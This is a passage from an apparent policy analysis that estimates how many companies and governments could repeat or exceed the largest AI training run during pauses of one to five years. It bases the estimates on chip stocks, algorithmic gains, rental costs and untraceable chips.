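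After three years, algorithms have improved 5.5-fold, so matching the old run takes 3.6×10^26 FLOP. The run uses 47,000 H100e, and an actor needs a fleet of 187,000 H100e to carry it out. If chip additions stay flat, the world has 112 million H100e by then, so 0.17% of them is enough.

The number of actors with at least 0.17% of the world's chips depends on how the chips are distributed. The next table shows two hypothetical distributions. In the concentrated one, the top five actors hold 70%, about the share the five largest owners hold today. In the dispersed one, the top five hold 30%, slightly less than the share the five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The sizes of the smaller fleets are guesses, chosen so that each distribution adds up to 100%.

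| Size of each fleet, as a share of the world's stock | Number of actors, concentrated | Number of actors, dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5 | 0 |
| 6% | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5% | 10 | 20 |
| 0.25% | 40 | 80 |
| 0.025% | 200 | 800 |

The results below use the chip stocks and software factors of the four cases from the previous section.

| Case | Pause | Fleet needed (H100e) | Share of the world's stock | Actors, concentrated | Actors, dispersed |
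|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | | 1,030,000 | 2.6% | 5 | 5 |
| Growth continues, power-limited | 1 year | 410,000 | 0.44% | 15 | 25 |
| | 3 years | 130,000 | 0.046% | 55 | 105 |
| | 5 years | 51,000 | 0.008% | 255 | 905 |
| Additions stay flat | 1 year | 450,000 | 0.65% | 15 | 25 |
| | 3 years | 187,000 | 0.17% | 55 | 105 |
| | 5 years | 103,000 | 0.07% | 55 | 105 |
| Compute growth frozen | 1 year | 510,000 | 1.3% | 15 | 25 |
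| | 3 years | 290,000 | 0.7% | 15 | 25 |
| | 5 years | 190,000 | 0.5% | 15 | 25 |
| Training-capable chips phased out | 1 year | 540,000 | 1.6% | 5 | 5 |
| | 3 years | 340,000 | 1.6% | 5 | 5 |
| | 5 years | 260,000 | 1.7% | 5 | 5 |

The design of the pause affects the five-year count much more than the pattern of ownership does. With power-limited growth, several hundred actors could repeat the run after five years. Under a phase-out, only about five could, because the stock shrinks almost as fast as the required fleet. But the next group of actors has 1.5% each, just below the 1.6% needed, so a slightly different assumption would triple or quintuple the phase-out count.

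The counts jump because the fleets come in a few fixed sizes. The counts are best read as "about five", "a dozen or two", "around a hundred" and "hundreds". If developers used half their fleets for the run instead of a quarter, the 10 or 20 actors with 1.5% would qualify on the first day.

Chinese companies would probably join the count within a year. Epoch AI puts all Chinese owners into one group, so there are no good figures for individual companies. If five companies split the group's 4.6 million H100e equally, each would have 920,000. That is slightly too few at the start of the pause but twice what an actor needs after one year.

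The counts for repeating the last run are, if anything, too low, because they use the gain for frontier runs rather than the faster catch-up rates. At a tenfold gain each year, repeating the run after three years would take about 260 H100e, or around 100 of Nvidia's B300s. A rate between the two would still add many actors.

The table also leaves out renters, who don't need a fleet. At the 2024 price of $1.95 an hour, renting the chips for the original run would cost about $1.8 billion. With power-limited growth, better algorithms would reduce the bill to about $720 million after one year, $230 million after three and $90 million after five, even if rents never fell. Many companies and most governments could afford $90 million. Finding the chips would be harder after one year, when a renter would need about 100,000 H100e, than after five, when it would need about 13,000. Industry insiders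 quoted by Hindustan Times say clusters big enough to train new models are already hard to find.

Secret fleets could also add to the count. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could not trace about 1.5% of existing chips, or 600,000 H100e of the January 2027 stock.

To carry out the run, a company needs enough chips, data, engineers who have run large training jobs, and the new algorithms. The table counts everyone who has the hardware for the run, including some who would fail at it.

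### Who could carry out the new largest run?

The new largest run uses 4% of the world's stock by definition. This share is 3.7 million H100e after one year of power-limited growth, 11 million after three and 26 million after five. An actor that puts a quarter of its fleet into the run needs 16% of the stock, however long the pause lasts. Better algorithms don't lower that share, because the leaders use them too.

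OpenAI barely qualifies, with about 17% of the stock in January 2027. Epoch AI forecasts about 12% for Anthropic in 2026. If developers committed half their fleets, they would need 8% of the stock, and Anthropic would qualify too. So would Google DeepMind if it had kept its 10%. If they committed their whole fleets, they would need 4%, and Meta and perhaps SpaceXAI would also qualify. The count therefore ranges from one to five, depending on how much other work a developer would give up.

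In both invented patterns, all five leaders could carry out the run, using half their fleets in the concentrated pattern and about two-thirds in the dispersed one. Nobody outside the top five could do it in either pattern, after one year or after five.

More actors could carry out a run a tenth of that size. An actor would need 1.6% of the world's stock if it committed a quarter of its fleet to the run, or 0.8% if it committed half. Five actors meet the first threshold, and 15 or 25 meet the second. This is consistent with Epoch AI's projection for 2030, which puts 3 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in the low scenario, 11 in the median and 56 in the high one.

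Owners could change the count by taking back the chips they rent out. Google owns a quarter of the world's compute and could carry out the new largest run with a quarter of its fleet, but only if it stopped renting chips to Anthropic and other customers. The other four big owners average about 11% each, so they would have to commit more than a third of their fleets, and most of them would break contracts with the developers best able to use the chips.

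A government could overrule those contracts. The United States, with about 72% of the world's AI compute on its territory, would need less than 6% of its chips for the run. China would need about 40% of its compute, which is spread over sites far smaller than the American ones and includes many Huawei chips. It could not use chips rented abroad if the American restriction held. All other countries together have 18%, so any one of them would need more than a fifth of that total just to reach 4%.
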